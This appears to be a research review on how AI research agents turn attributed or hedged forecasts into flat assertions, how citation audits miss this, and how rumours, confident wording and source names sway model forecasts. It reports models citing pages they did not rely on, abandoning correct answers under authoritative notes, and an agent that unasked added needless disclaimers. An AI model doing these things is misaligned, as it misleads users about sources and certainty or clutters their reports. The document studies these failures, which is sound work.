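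Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, replied that whether overgeneralising is a mistake depends on what a summary is for. A patient may be better off with "statins reduce cardiovascular events" than with a paragraph about trial populations, because many trials support the general claim. However, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such sentences differently. The defence is also weaker for forecasts. No body of trials supports the airline analyst's prediction, so an agent that leaves out "an analyst said" removes the main information the user needs to judge the claim.

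These experiments all tested whether models keep expressions of doubt. Confident predictions don't contain any, so a model could pass every such test and still present those predictions to the user as facts.

### How a forecast becomes an assertion

A deep research tool rewrites its material several times. This invented example shows how the analyst's forecast could change at each stage:

| Stage | Text | What has gone |
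|---|---|---|
| Page | "Completion this year is certain," an analyst said. | Nothing |
| Note | Merger certain to complete this year (article, 12 May) | The analyst |
| Condensed notes | Merger to complete this year | The date, and the word "certain" |
| Merged with other notes | Shareholders vote on 30 September and the merger completes by the end of the year. | The difference between a scheduled event and a forecast |

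Each version is a reasonable shortening of the one before. But the claim sounds more like a fact after the word "certain" is dropped, because people rarely call something certain unless there is some doubt about it.

*MuninAI* (2026) describes a similar chain in a research assistant that groups can run on their own computers. The agent turns quotations into notes, notes into sections and sections into a finished document, and the paper calls these three steps "lossy". Each note has fields for the claim, a value, a unit, a supporting quotation, a reference and the question it helps to answer, but none for the speaker. The quotation shows that the claim came from an analyst only if the model copies the words "an analyst said" along with the rest.

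*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines a deep research tool in which researcher agents write one-page notes and a writer agent turns them into a report. The paper's instructions to human checkers warn that the writer may also use the titles in its list of sources. A headline such as "Airlines to merge by Christmas" could therefore end up in the report even if the article below it was worded much more cautiously.

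The same instructions tell the checkers to compare the report with the notes, the plan and the list of sources. This is a sensible way to find errors the writer introduced, but it can't catch a forecast that the researcher had already written down as fact, because the report would match the notes. Someone would also have to compare the notes with the original pages, and then check whether the report's citations lead to the right pages.

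The Finnish broadcaster Yle told the EBU that AI assistants often combine articles published at different times into one misleading story. An evaluator at SVT described one of Gemini's answers about Orbán as a "mishmash" of facts, opinions, judgements and analysis that an average reader would struggle to tell apart.

Small losses can add up. If each of three steps independently kept the analyst's name 90% of the time, the name would survive all three 73% of the time. In practice, losses don't always accumulate this way. When Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times, the share of medical sentences that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain rose from 20% after the first paraphrase to 40% after the fifth. In the scientific sentences, most of the change happened in the first paraphrase and little changed afterwards. The medical sentences contained about three times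 as many expressions of uncertainty per 100 words, so later paraphrases had more of them to remove.

Extra steps can also add unnecessary caution. *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (2026) describes a writing agent that created a reviewer, without being asked to, and had it look for weak points. The reviewer's concerns then appeared in the report as disclaimers. In another example, the source gave a target of cutting the average processing time from 14 days to five by 31 December, and the model added that this didn't mean the target had been met. That was true, but the draft had never suggested otherwise. A report full of such remarks would make it harder for users to notice the warnings that matter.

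### Why does it happen?

The simplest explanation is that models drop phrases like "an analyst said" and "possibly" to save space, since the sentence still makes sense without them. This must account for some of the losses, but probably not most of them. In the clinical test, certainty changed more often when the task was to simplify the language for patients than when it was to shorten the text. Belem and colleagues saw many changes even when a model only had to paraphrase one sentence, and differences in length didn't fully explain them.

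Another possibility is that training rewards decisive answers. The EBU cites OpenAI's argument that models learn to guess because tests give them no credit for admitting uncertainty. But that argument concerns a model's confidence in its own answers, and a model could be overconfident in those and still report an analyst's doubts correctly. Belem and colleagues cite more relevant work, in which models began to prefer confident phrases after training on human ratings, and the ratings themselves penalised uncertainty. But that work tested question answering, not rewriting. Settling the question would require giving a model the same rewriting task before and after such training.

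Models may also be imitating how people write, though that doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Science journalists often leave out hedges, and in the newspaper task some models switched to phrases like "Scientists have discovered". But when Belem and colleagues applied the same measure to real news reports of the findings, certainty had changed in only 24% of them, compared with 44% to 75% for the models. The comparison is loose because the journalists had more context and weren't trying to preserve a single sentence.

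At least in science, whether a model rates a claim as true doesn't explain why it makes the claim firmer or softer. Belem and colleagues asked the models whether claims were true and found no meaningful link between their answers and how they changed the wording. Randomness doesn't explain the errors either. Peters and Chin-Yee had suggested lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's word choice varies, but setting it to zero made the distortion worse in the later study.

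Finally, the overstatement may come from the source. Earlier research suggests that news and social media inflate around 30% of the scientific findings they report, so a hedge may already be gone when the agent opens the page. Company websites are also a problem. When the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle asked Gemini what Nvidia is famous for, half the sources Gemini cited were Nvidia's own pages, and the answer read like a press release. Press releases often contain confident predictions.

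Poor sources can't explain the clinical results, because the doctors had written "possible", or the NATO answer, which came from an interview with a named politician. On the open web, though, poor sources may matter more than anything else. When an article's writer says in their own voice that the airlines will be one company by Christmas, an agent that copies the sentence perfectly still presents a forecast as fact. To be faithful, it has to add a phrase such as "the article predicts".

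### Nobody has counted forecasts

No published study seems to measure how often AI answers turn forecasts into facts. The closest is *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026), which describes a way for one model to judge another's summaries using a list of questions. One question is whether the summary describes something as having happened when it is planned, proposed or speculative in the source. But the method combines the answers to all the questions into a single verdict on the summary, and the paper gives no separate rate for this error.

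The broadcasters' test offers limited evidence on how assistants handle statements about the future. One question asked how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup, a scheduled event. Leaving sourcing aside, 9% of the answers had significant problems, the lowest share for any question. The assistants had more difficulty with predictions that had gone out of date. In May 2025, Gemini and ChatGPT both gave answers that treated Trump's return to the presidency as a possibility, months after it had happened.

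The example closest to a forecast restated as fact concerned the earthquake in Myanmar. Soon after it struck, the US Geological Survey used a model to estimate how many people might have died. Weeks later, when the Italian broadcaster Rai asked for the death toll, Perplexity gave the range of 10,000 to 100,000 and added that the figures "have not been officially confirmed". This was the wrong caveat because it made the estimate sound like a count awaiting confirmation. Gemini's answer to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE was that the agency had initially estimated that the toll could exceed 10,000. This was more accurate because it identified the figure as the agency's estimate, but it omitted the probability. The agency's model had given a 35% chance of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths.

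The EBU discusses the earthquake answers as examples of missing context, not of confusing opinion with fact. So even if the assistants had restated many forecasts as facts, the 6% might not include those cases.

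## Does a citation show that a prediction was reported faithfully?

A citation usually doesn't show that a prediction was reported faithfully. A citation that passes the standard checks shows that the linked page contains the claim in some form, but those checks rarely distinguish a page that states the claim as fact from one that only quotes someone who predicted it.

### How researchers check citations

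Most citation audits follow roughly the same steps. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, and a program downloads the text of the pages linked beside each claim. A judge then decides whether each page supports its claim. The judge can be a person, but in large audits it is nearly always another model.

These decisions produce two scores. *Citation recall* is the share of claims needing a source that have a supporting citation. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Suppose an answer about the airlines makes five claims that need a source and gives one link for each of four claims. If three of the linked pages support their claims, recall is 3/5, or 60%, and precision is 3/4, or 75%. An agent could raise its precision by citing only its safest claims, so auditors usually report both scores.

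Citation recall tends to be low when no page on the web answers the question directly. An early audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), found an average recall of 44.3% on open-ended essay questions and attributed it to the lack of such pages. Many questions about the future also have no page that answers them directly.

Both scores depend on what counts as support. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a standard called *attributable to identified sources*. A sentence meets it if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence when it begins "According to [the source]". The reader has to know what the sentence means in context, including who "he" is and when someone wrote it. For example, "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true or false only relative to a date. The standard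 deliberately doesn't test whether the source is right.

### How a laundered forecast passes

Suppose an agent writes "The merger will close this year" and links to the invented article about the airlines. The article reports only that an analyst said the merger was certain to close this year. A lenient judge would pass the claim because the merger, outcome and year all match.

Judges' instructions often leave room for this. The judge in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* rates a statement "fully supported" if "most information in the statement is supported by or extracted from the documents". Everything in the agent's sentence is in the article, so it could easily get the top rating. A stricter judge would reject the sentence, because reporting that an analyst said something is different from saying it. To do this consistently, the judge would have to compare four things:

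| | In the article | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | An analyst | Nobody named, so the agent itself |
| Claim type | Forecast | Reads like a settled plan |
| Certainty | "Certain" | "Will", with no hedge |
| Date | 12 May | None, so it reads as current |

Of the four, the answer kept only the certainty. A judge that looked only for dropped hedges would pass this answer, because the analyst never hedged. For confident predictions, the most useful thing to check is the speaker.

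The "According to" test handles the analyst's forecast fairly well. "According to the article, the merger will close this year" sounds wrong to a careful reader, since the article doesn't say so itself. The test fails when the forecast is the writer's own. "According to the article, the airlines will be one company by Christmas" is accurate, so an agent that states this forecast as fact passes, even though the user never sees the attribution the judge added.

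### What audits of public systems have found

Many citations fail even the lenient test. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports results as of August 2025 for public search and deep research systems given 303 questions. Of these, 168 were debate questions worded to favour one side, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. The other 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. A model compared each statement in the answers with the pages the system had listed.

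| Deep research mode | One-sided answers to debate questions | Statements no listed page supported | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% | 12.5% | 79% |
| You.com | 63% | 74.6% | 72% |
| Gemini | 80% | 53.6% | 50% |
| Copilot | 95% | 90.2% | 62% |
| Perplexity | 63% | 97.5% | 58% |

The third column covers only statements relevant to the question. The paper calls precision "citation accuracy" and gives Gemini's as 40% in its text but 50% in its table.

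The highest figures for unsupported statements are doubtful. Perplexity's answers averaged about 30 statements and six citations. If 58% of the citations were accurate, the average answer had three or four statements supported by a listed page. But the 97.5% figure implies only about one supported relevant statement for every six answers. Both figures could be right only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements the judge considered irrelevant. That is unlikely, because the judge was told that sentences with citations are almost always relevant. The judge's verdicts also had a correlation of only 0.62 with people's on 100 checks.

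The one-sidedness partly comes from the questions. GPT-5's deep research mode produced arguments for a bottled water ban when asked why there should be one, and arguments against it when asked why there shouldn't. A user who asks for one side's reasons arguably gets what they wanted. One-sidedness is a bigger problem for forecasts, because someone who asks why a merger will fail usually also wants to know whether it will. An answer that quotes only pessimistic analysts could have perfect citations and still leave the user with a poor estimate of the merger's chances.

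Ordinary chat assistants did better in a test based on fact-checking. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, sometimes as a user checking the claim and sometimes as a user who believed it. The cited pages supported 74% of the scored claims in Qwen Chat's answers, the lowest share, and 86% in Perplexity's, the highest. This test was probably easier, because fact-checkers had already published articles on these exact subjects. The scoring was also generous, since a sentence with no link of its own could count as supported by any page cited in the conversation.

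More searching doesn't seem to fix the problem. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), an audit of 14 models, found that their links consistently worked and led to relevant pages, but their factual accuracy was weaker and fell as they searched more.

Reading more of each page may help. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, tested a model small enough to run on a laptop. Showing it the first 1,500 characters of each source, instead of 400, raised the share of cited claims supported by their sources from 45% to 58%, though larger models may behave differently. A longer extract is also more likely to include an attribution such as "an analyst said", but Chaganti didn't test this.

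### Do audits count lost hedges and lost speakers?

At least one large audit labels lost hedges, but it leaves them out of its failure rate. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites to ten models with web search. A judge then gave each of 761,495 citations one of five labels:

| Label | What it means | Counts as a failure |
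|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page supports every claim | No |
| Amplified | The answer drops a critical qualifier | No |
| Contradicted | The answer makes a hedged claim unconditional, or reverses it | No |
| Misattributed | The page has only loosely related evidence | Yes |
| Fabricated | The page supports none of the claim | Yes |

The 30.6% failure rate excludes answers that turned "may" into "will". Seo and colleagues explain that the cited page still contains the claim in some form, so a user who opens it can find it. This is sensible for counting invented claims, but it makes the figure nearly useless for judging how faithfully models report forecasts. The scale also has no label for answers that omit who made the prediction, since "misattributed" here means that the evidence is weak, not that the answer names the wrong person.

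Seo and colleagues report that few citations fell between full support and complete fabrication, whereas Belem and colleagues found that models often change how certain a claim sounds when they rewrite it. The questions may explain some of the difference, because they covered subjects such as programming, cooking and law, where sources often give plain instructions. Each cited passage also got only one label, so a passage labelled as having a serious error could also have lost a hedge without this being recorded. GPT-4o mini, a small older model, assigned the labels, but it agreed closely with people on a sample of 200 citations, so it probably didn't miss many of the hedges it was asked to look for.

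The comparison between companies is less reliable. Failure rates ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9% for the worst model. Anthropic and Google return the passage each citation covers, but for OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the researchers had to take two sentences around each link. Some of those links may therefore have failed because of a neighbouring sentence they were never meant to support.

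Other audits come close to measuring the problem without doing so:

- Narayanan Venkit and colleagues scored how confident answers to debate questions sounded, but didn't compare this with how confident the pages sounded. An answer counted as overconfident only if it was one-sided and had the highest confidence score. Copilot's deep research mode was therefore one-sided on 95% of debate questions and never overconfident. An answer that calmly removed every hedge could pass.
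- Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CompareDR*, compared 360 reports from nine research systems. Their checker gives separate verdicts on the citation and on the fact, and its instructions tell it to preserve dates and qualifications. But it checks only claims that could affect the comparison, and its findings feed into broader scores, so there is no separate count of lost hedges.
- Vykopal and colleagues gave statements about what someone else had claimed their own label, "reported claim", and then left them out of the scoring. They did this because the judge would otherwise treat an assistant's mention of a false rumour as if the assistant had asserted it.

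A citation score that leaves out claims attributed to someone else can reward answers for stating forecasts as facts. Suppose an answer about the airlines contains two factual claims and two forecasts, and the cited page supports only one of the factual claims. If the answer states both forecasts as facts and a lenient judge passes them, it scores 3 out of 4, or 75%. If it correctly says who made each forecast, the forecasts aren't counted, and the answer scores only 1 out of 2, or 50%, despite being more faithful.

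People can do this kind of check, as the European broadcasters' journalists did when they marked answers that confused opinion with fact. It could probably be automated too, since audits already compare the claim with the page, and Belem and colleagues have shown that a model can judge which of two sentences sounds more certain. An auditor would also need to use the model to check who makes the claim on the page and whether the answer names them.

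### Finding the step that caused the error

Auditing the finished answer shows a developer that something went wrong, but not which step caused it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* describes a way to trace errors through three open deep research systems, in which several agents pass notes to a lead agent, the *orchestrator*. A judge first checks each sentence of the report against the original documents. If a sentence fails, the judge checks the material that the last agent received. If that material doesn't support the sentence, or the agent mishandled the citations, the error began with that agent. Otherwise the judge moves back to the agent that wrote the material and repeats the test.

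Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report began with the orchestrator, even though it was one of the less error-prone agents. It made mistakes in 31% of its sampled sentences, compared with 71% for the researcher agents. This makes sense because the orchestrator writes the report itself, while much of what the researcher agents write never reaches the report.

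Agents that summarised one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, in 1% to 15% of sentences. When AI-Q summarised several documents at once, 62% of its sentences had mistakes. An agent could also most easily attach one analyst's forecast to another article's date when combining pages, although the study didn't cover this kind of mistake.

The method sorts errors into four types: invented claims, reliance on material that had no citation, missing citations and incomplete citations. None of them covers a report that drops a prediction's hedge or leaves out who made it. A claim that goes beyond its source could count as invented, but only if the judge flags it. If the judge accepts "The merger will close this year" at the start, the method does no tracing. The judge also isn't always right about the error types it does cover. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, its verdict matched people's 76%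 of the time.

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose that agents record the evidence for each claim while they work, so that nobody has to reconstruct it later. They argue that ordinary logs show which searches an agent ran but not why it believed a claim. Their record would link each claim to particular passages and reasoning steps, and mark whether each passage supports or contradicts it. They suggest four measures:

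- *Provenance coverage* is the share of claims that someone can trace all the way back to a source.
- *Provenance soundness* is the share of citations whose source really supports the claim.
- *Contradiction transparency* is the share of conflicts between sources that the agent reports.
- *Audit effort* is the time an expert needs to check a claim.

Contradiction transparency would be particularly useful for forecasts. Suppose one page quotes the analyst who is certain the merger will be completed, and another quotes a lawyer who expects the regulator to block it. An answer that mentions only the analyst could have 100% citation precision but would have zero contradiction transparency.

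The proposed record still wouldn't prevent laundering. Like the notes kept by QUEST and MuninAI, it has no field for the speaker, and it has none for how certain they were. An agent could therefore store "The merger will close this year" with a link to the right passage and mark it as supported. Both fields would be easy to add.

### Support, truth and reliance

Even a strict judge who compared speakers and dates would establish only that the page supports the claim, not that the claim is true. If the merger closes, the laundered answer will look accurate in hindsight, even though the agent misreported the article. An auditor who waits for the outcome before grading the answer could easily miss that error.

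A page can support a claim and still be a bad source, so a good support score is weak evidence that an agent chose good sources. Vykopal and colleagues found that when Qwen Chat's answers cited at least one source with a poor reputation for accuracy, such sources supported about 60% of the answer's factual claims. Chaganti found that, with 1,500 characters of each source, a small model's citations supported its claims 58% of the time, both when it had the right papers and when it had whatever its search found.

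Seo and colleagues report that all ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited US National Institutes of Health pages that supported what they wrote. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of those citations failed to support their claims.

A page can also support a claim that the model got from somewhere else. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the term *post-rationalization* for cases where a model writes an answer from what it learned in training, then cites a page that seems to fit. They found that for up to 57% of citations, the model had not relied on the cited document.

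Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether a model relied on the passages it cited. A small model answered a question from five passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words from its answer into a passage it hadn't cited and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still among the five passages.

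The citation moved to the altered passage in about 14% of cases on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% on a third set and 3% on questions based on other web pages. Three versions of the model given extra training to search and answer correctly did no better overall. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions. The experiment shows that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, but their conclusion goes slightly further than this, because ordinary pages don't contain words planted from the model's own answer. Larger models that choose their own pages may also behave differently.

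When an agent cites a forecast, it matters which source the agent relied on, because the user may judge the forecast by the source cited. Suppose an agent reads "The merger will close this year" in the airlines' own press release, then links to a newspaper article because it quotes an analyst saying something similar. A user who follows the link finds an analyst with no obvious stake in the deal, and may trust the forecast more than if it came from the airlines. Naming the analyst in the answer would make this worse, because the agent would be giving a real quotation as the reason for a belief it took from the airlines.

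## How do retrieved rumours and confident wording change a model's judgement?

Retrieved news improves current models' forecasts on average, but even genuine articles can pull those forecasts towards a rumour or whatever the latest headlines predict. In experiments on factual questions, assertive wording adds to that pull, but nobody seems to have repeated those experiments with forecasts from web pages.

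### Forecasts with and without news

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested what happens when a model reads news before it forecasts. They took 150 questions from prediction markets, 25 in each of six fields, about events in the first seven months of 2025. Four models answered yes or no to each question and said how confident they were. They did this once with only the question and its date, and once with up to ten news snippets from before that date. The table gives the percentage of right answers without news and then with it:

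| Field | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 56 → 60 | 40 → 68 | 44 → 56 | 48 → 52 | 47 → 59 |
| Sports | 52 → 56 | 60 → 56 | 48 → 60 | 48 → 64 | 52 → 59 |
| Politics | 64 → 72 | 72 → 68 | 68 → 64 | 64 → 68 | 67 → 68 |
| Geopolitics | 84 → 84 | 88 → 76 | 84 → 80 | 84 → 80 | 85 → 80 |
| Technology | 68 → 68 | 72 → 64 | 68 → 52 | 64 → 48 | 68 → 58 |
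| Entertainment | 52 → 56 | 64 → 44 | 68 → 56 | 68 → 40 | 63 → 49 |

The news barely changed the models' overall accuracy. They got 382 of 600 answers right without it and 373 with it. But it helped all four models in finance and badly hurt three of them in entertainment.

Each cell has 25 questions, so one question changes the score by four percentage points. The two largest changes, GPT-4.1's gain in finance and DeepSeek-R1's loss in entertainment, are each a net change of seven questions. They are the most extreme of 24 results, so luck probably explains part of both. Agreement between the models adds little evidence, because they all read the same snippets.

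GPT-5, the newest of the four models, didn't lose accuracy in any field, and its correct answers rose from 94 to 99. This small gain is weak evidence that stronger models handle news better.

The paper's Brier scores are harder to trust. GPT-4.1 scored 0.40 on geopolitics without news while choosing the right answer 88% of the time, which shouldn't be possible. Even with 50% confidence in every right answer and 100% in every wrong one, it would have scored 0.34. The model may have reported its confidence in its answer, which was then scored as the probability of "yes".

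### Two examples of news misleading a model

One question, dated 11 June 2025, was whether the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' share prices, would be above 6,050 two days later. Without news, the model estimated a 34% chance. Its estimate rose to 54% after it read that the index was "flirting with 6000" and that strategists had raised their targets. The index didn't end up above 6,050. Karkar and Chopra call this *recency bias*, giving the latest news too much weight compared with longer-run patterns.

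In its written reasoning, the model cited a Barclays target of 6,050, but that was a year-end forecast and had little bearing on the next two days. It also treated a rise of 0.8% in two days as roughly a coin flip, though a rise that large should happen a little under 30% of the time if the index's daily changes have a standard deviation of about 1%.

The snippets did give the approximate level of the index, which was useful because the model had been guessing at anything from 5,800 to over 6,000. A better forecaster could have used the level and ignored the strategists. Still, one miss at 54% is weak evidence of bad judgement.

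The other example shows *rumour overweighting*, or relying too much on unconfirmed reports and speculation. The question was whether tariffs on China would go above 150% by the end of June. According to the main text of the paper, the model first answered no with 85% confidence. After reading headlines that tariffs were "likely" to rise to 150%, it answered yes with 65% confidence. The question required a tariff actually in force, which the headlines described only as a possibility, and no such tariff came.

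The paper's appendix gives a different account, in which the model answers no both times and its probability of "yes" rises from 12% to 42%. The main text mentions headlines from late April and May, but the model's reasoning dates the question to 11 April, so the model should never have seen them.

Part of the rise to 42% was also reasonable. In the appendix version, the model had learned from the snippets that tariffs might already be as high as 145%. That figure was reported, though unsettled, and from there tariffs would need to rise only slightly to reach 150%. So the example shows that news changed the model's estimate a lot, but it doesn't clearly show that a rumour did.

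Karkar and Chopra describe one more failure, *definition drift*, in which search results change how the model interprets the question. A model was asked whether applications to an academic programme called MATS would open in March. After it retrieved snippets about the Mid-America Trucking Show, it lowered its estimate from 58% to 35%, but the applications did open in March.

The paper gives one example of each failure but doesn't count how often each occurred. It also doesn't separate snippets that reported facts from snippets that made predictions, so it can't show which kind caused the failures.

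Models can also react too little to new information. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) paired questions from the forecasting website Metaculus with related news items, producing 1,613 pairs. They compared how much each model changed its forecast after reading the item with how much the site's forecasters changed theirs over the same period. The models often moved in the right direction, but much less than the people did. The models were small and open, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The people could also read everything else published at the time, which may explain part of the gap.

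### Does confident wording persuade a model?

In the best-known early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) found that confident wording didn't change a model's judgement. They collected contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web pages on both sides. They showed a model one paragraph arguing for yes and one arguing for no, and recorded which side it chose. Then they edited the "yes" paragraphs to see which changes made the model answer yes more often.

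Relevance mattered most. Opening a paragraph with a statement that it was about the question raised its win rate substantially. Changes of style had little effect. Making every sentence "extremely confident" had either no effect or a slightly negative one, and adding scientific references didn't help either.

The study is mostly of historical interest because it tested older models, including GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and an early version of Claude. Its finding about relevance would still matter for forecasts if it held today, because forecasts often look like answers to the user's question.

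Wording had a large effect in a newer experiment. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) tested an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on 300 exam-style questions that it had answered correctly in all seven trial runs. Ni then added a short note to the prompt. The note recommended a wrong answer, either assertively ("The answer is B.") or with hedging ("I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure.").

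Assertive wording added 16 percentage points of error when the note stood alone and 27 when a false argument came with it. Saying that the note came from the session's organiser or a named professor, instead of another participant, added about 10 and 25 points. Which of the two authorities it was hardly mattered. Together these features took the model from almost no errors to almost nothing else:

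| Note in the prompt | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| Another participant, unsure, after the answer options | 6.6% |
| The organiser, certain, after the answer options | 49.9% |
| The organiser, certain, with a false argument, before the question | 90.0% |

The model knew the answers, so it could have safely ignored the notes, but it couldn't safely ignore every confident forecast. The experiment therefore shows that tone can change a model's judgement, but not that tone changes it too much when the question is about the future. The hedged note also openly admitted doubt, so the contrast is bigger than the one between "will" and "may" in a news article.

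Other models respond to confidence too. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) put 42,000 factual questions to 14 open-weight models, with a user suggesting an answer in 21 different ways. The user's apparent confidence was one of the three factors that mattered most. "I am not very sure" was the least persuasive wording, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Claiming to be an expert made little difference. "We think" was the most persuasive, and it cut accuracy by 29 points when the suggestion was wrong.

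Results about users may not carry over to web pages. Kumar (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found that models process users and sources differently. In three families of open-weight models, suppressing an internal signal associated with sources made the models follow a source's wrong answer 65 to 80 points less often, while suppressing the signal for users had a far smaller effect. Training a model to stop agreeing with its users could therefore leave it just as willing to believe a web page.

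Kumar also found that a single note claiming a "verified source" supported a wrong answer made seven of eight models abandon 45% to 88% of their right answers. More authoritative notes overturned more of them. Ni cites the same work for rates of 45% in Qwen3.5-27B but under 1% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ni's own results come only from Qwen3.5-27B, so they may not apply well to the models behind popular browsing agents.

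The null result from 2024 and the large effects from 2026 don't necessarily conflict. Wan and colleagues rewrote whole paragraphs, which may have removed persuasive details along with the hedges, and the model always had an opposing paragraph to compare. Ni changed one sentence and gave the model no opposing text. A browsing agent is closer to Wan's setup when it finds five pages that disagree about the merger, and closer to Ni's when it finds only a single snippet containing the word "certain".

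A model's own earlier reasoning also affects how easily a note changes its answer. In a further test, on harder questions, Ni put the model's correct reasoning back into the prompt before the misleading note, and the note then changed very few answers. But when the model's first answer was wrong, putting its reasoning back made it resist correction. A correct note fixed 80% of wrong answers without the earlier reasoning and 23% with it. An agent that writes down an estimate before reading any forecasts might therefore resist good forecasts as well as bad ones.

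### Which sources do models prefer?

Models also respond to the source named for a claim. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event, and varied the source named above each table. The models preferred a table with a source to one without, government bodies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers, but academic titles had only a small effect.

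That ranking makes sense for the facts in the tables, such as birth dates, because a civil registry has reliable records of them. The ranking is less useful for forecasts, because no registry holds the date of a future merger and a ministry may benefit from predicting that its own project will finish on time. A preference for popular sources could even make a model's judgement of forecasts worse, because Tetlock found that experts in demand were more overconfident than obscure ones.

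Most of the models also picked a side in most cases when they could have said that the question "can't be answered", even though they had no way of knowing which table was right.

In live web searches, preferences like these can outweigh quality. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search for products, hotels and academic papers. The researchers compared pairs of results in which the better item met one more of the user's requirements than the worse one. When the worse item came from a site the model tended to favour and the better one from a site it tended to avoid, the model chose the worse item 68% of the time, compared with 2% when the sites were reversed. Putting a favoured site's name on the same item also made the models choose it more often.

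Song and colleagues tested how agents choose hotels, not whether they believe claims. But an agent has to choose which pages to open before it can weigh the claims on them. If it favours certain sites, it may never see a better forecast on a site it tends to avoid.

Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o supporting evidence for science questions and varied how reliable it looked. Both models became more confident when the evidence came from a reputable source or was more detailed, more recent or experimental, but their accuracy didn't always improve. If newer models behave the same way, a recent forecast from a well-known bank could make an agent more confident without making it more accurate.

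### Does searching help overall?

Retrieved rumours and confident wording do change current models' judgement. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked eight models 287 questions as if the date were 1 July 2026. The models answered once without searching and again after searching an archive of older pages, the web or both. The setup was meant to block pages from after 1 July.

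They report a version of the Brier score on which higher is better. Always answering 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100.

| Model | No search | Archive only | Archive and web | Pages opened per question (archive and web) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.4 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.0 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.5 | 0.8 |
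| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.2 | 6.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.2 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 51.8 | 0.6 |

Searching helped every model, by 3.4 points on average. GPT-6 Astra's ordinary Brier score, for example, improved from about 0.21 to 0.17. The models that opened the most pages generally gained the most. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score without searching, but opened less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points.

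Wang and colleagues also counted the questions on which the models did better or worse, on average, than a constant 50% forecast. Searching moved 41 questions from worse to better and 11 from better to worse. On another 76, the models did worse than the constant forecast with or without searching.

One of the corrected questions asked whether the Bank of Korea would keep its interest rate at 2.50% in July. Without searching, the models extrapolated from a long run of unchanged rates and put the chance at 60% to 83%. After searching, they found that the bank's committee had split at its last vote and that its governor had given guidance about future rates. All of them cut their estimates to 30% or less, and the bank raised the rate. The governor's guidance deserved much more weight than an outside analyst's forecast because the governor had a say in the outcome.

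A rumour also distorted forecasts of whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test of its Gaganyaan spacecraft by 15 September. Every model put the chance at 40% or less when using only the news archive, but four put it between 50% and 75% when using only web search. Two of those four cited a launch window that had circulated on social media, and gave it more weight than newer guidance from the head of the programme, who expected a launch at the end of 2026 or later. The launch didn't happen by the deadline. Wang and colleagues suggest that models respond more to how specific a report is than to who issued it and when.

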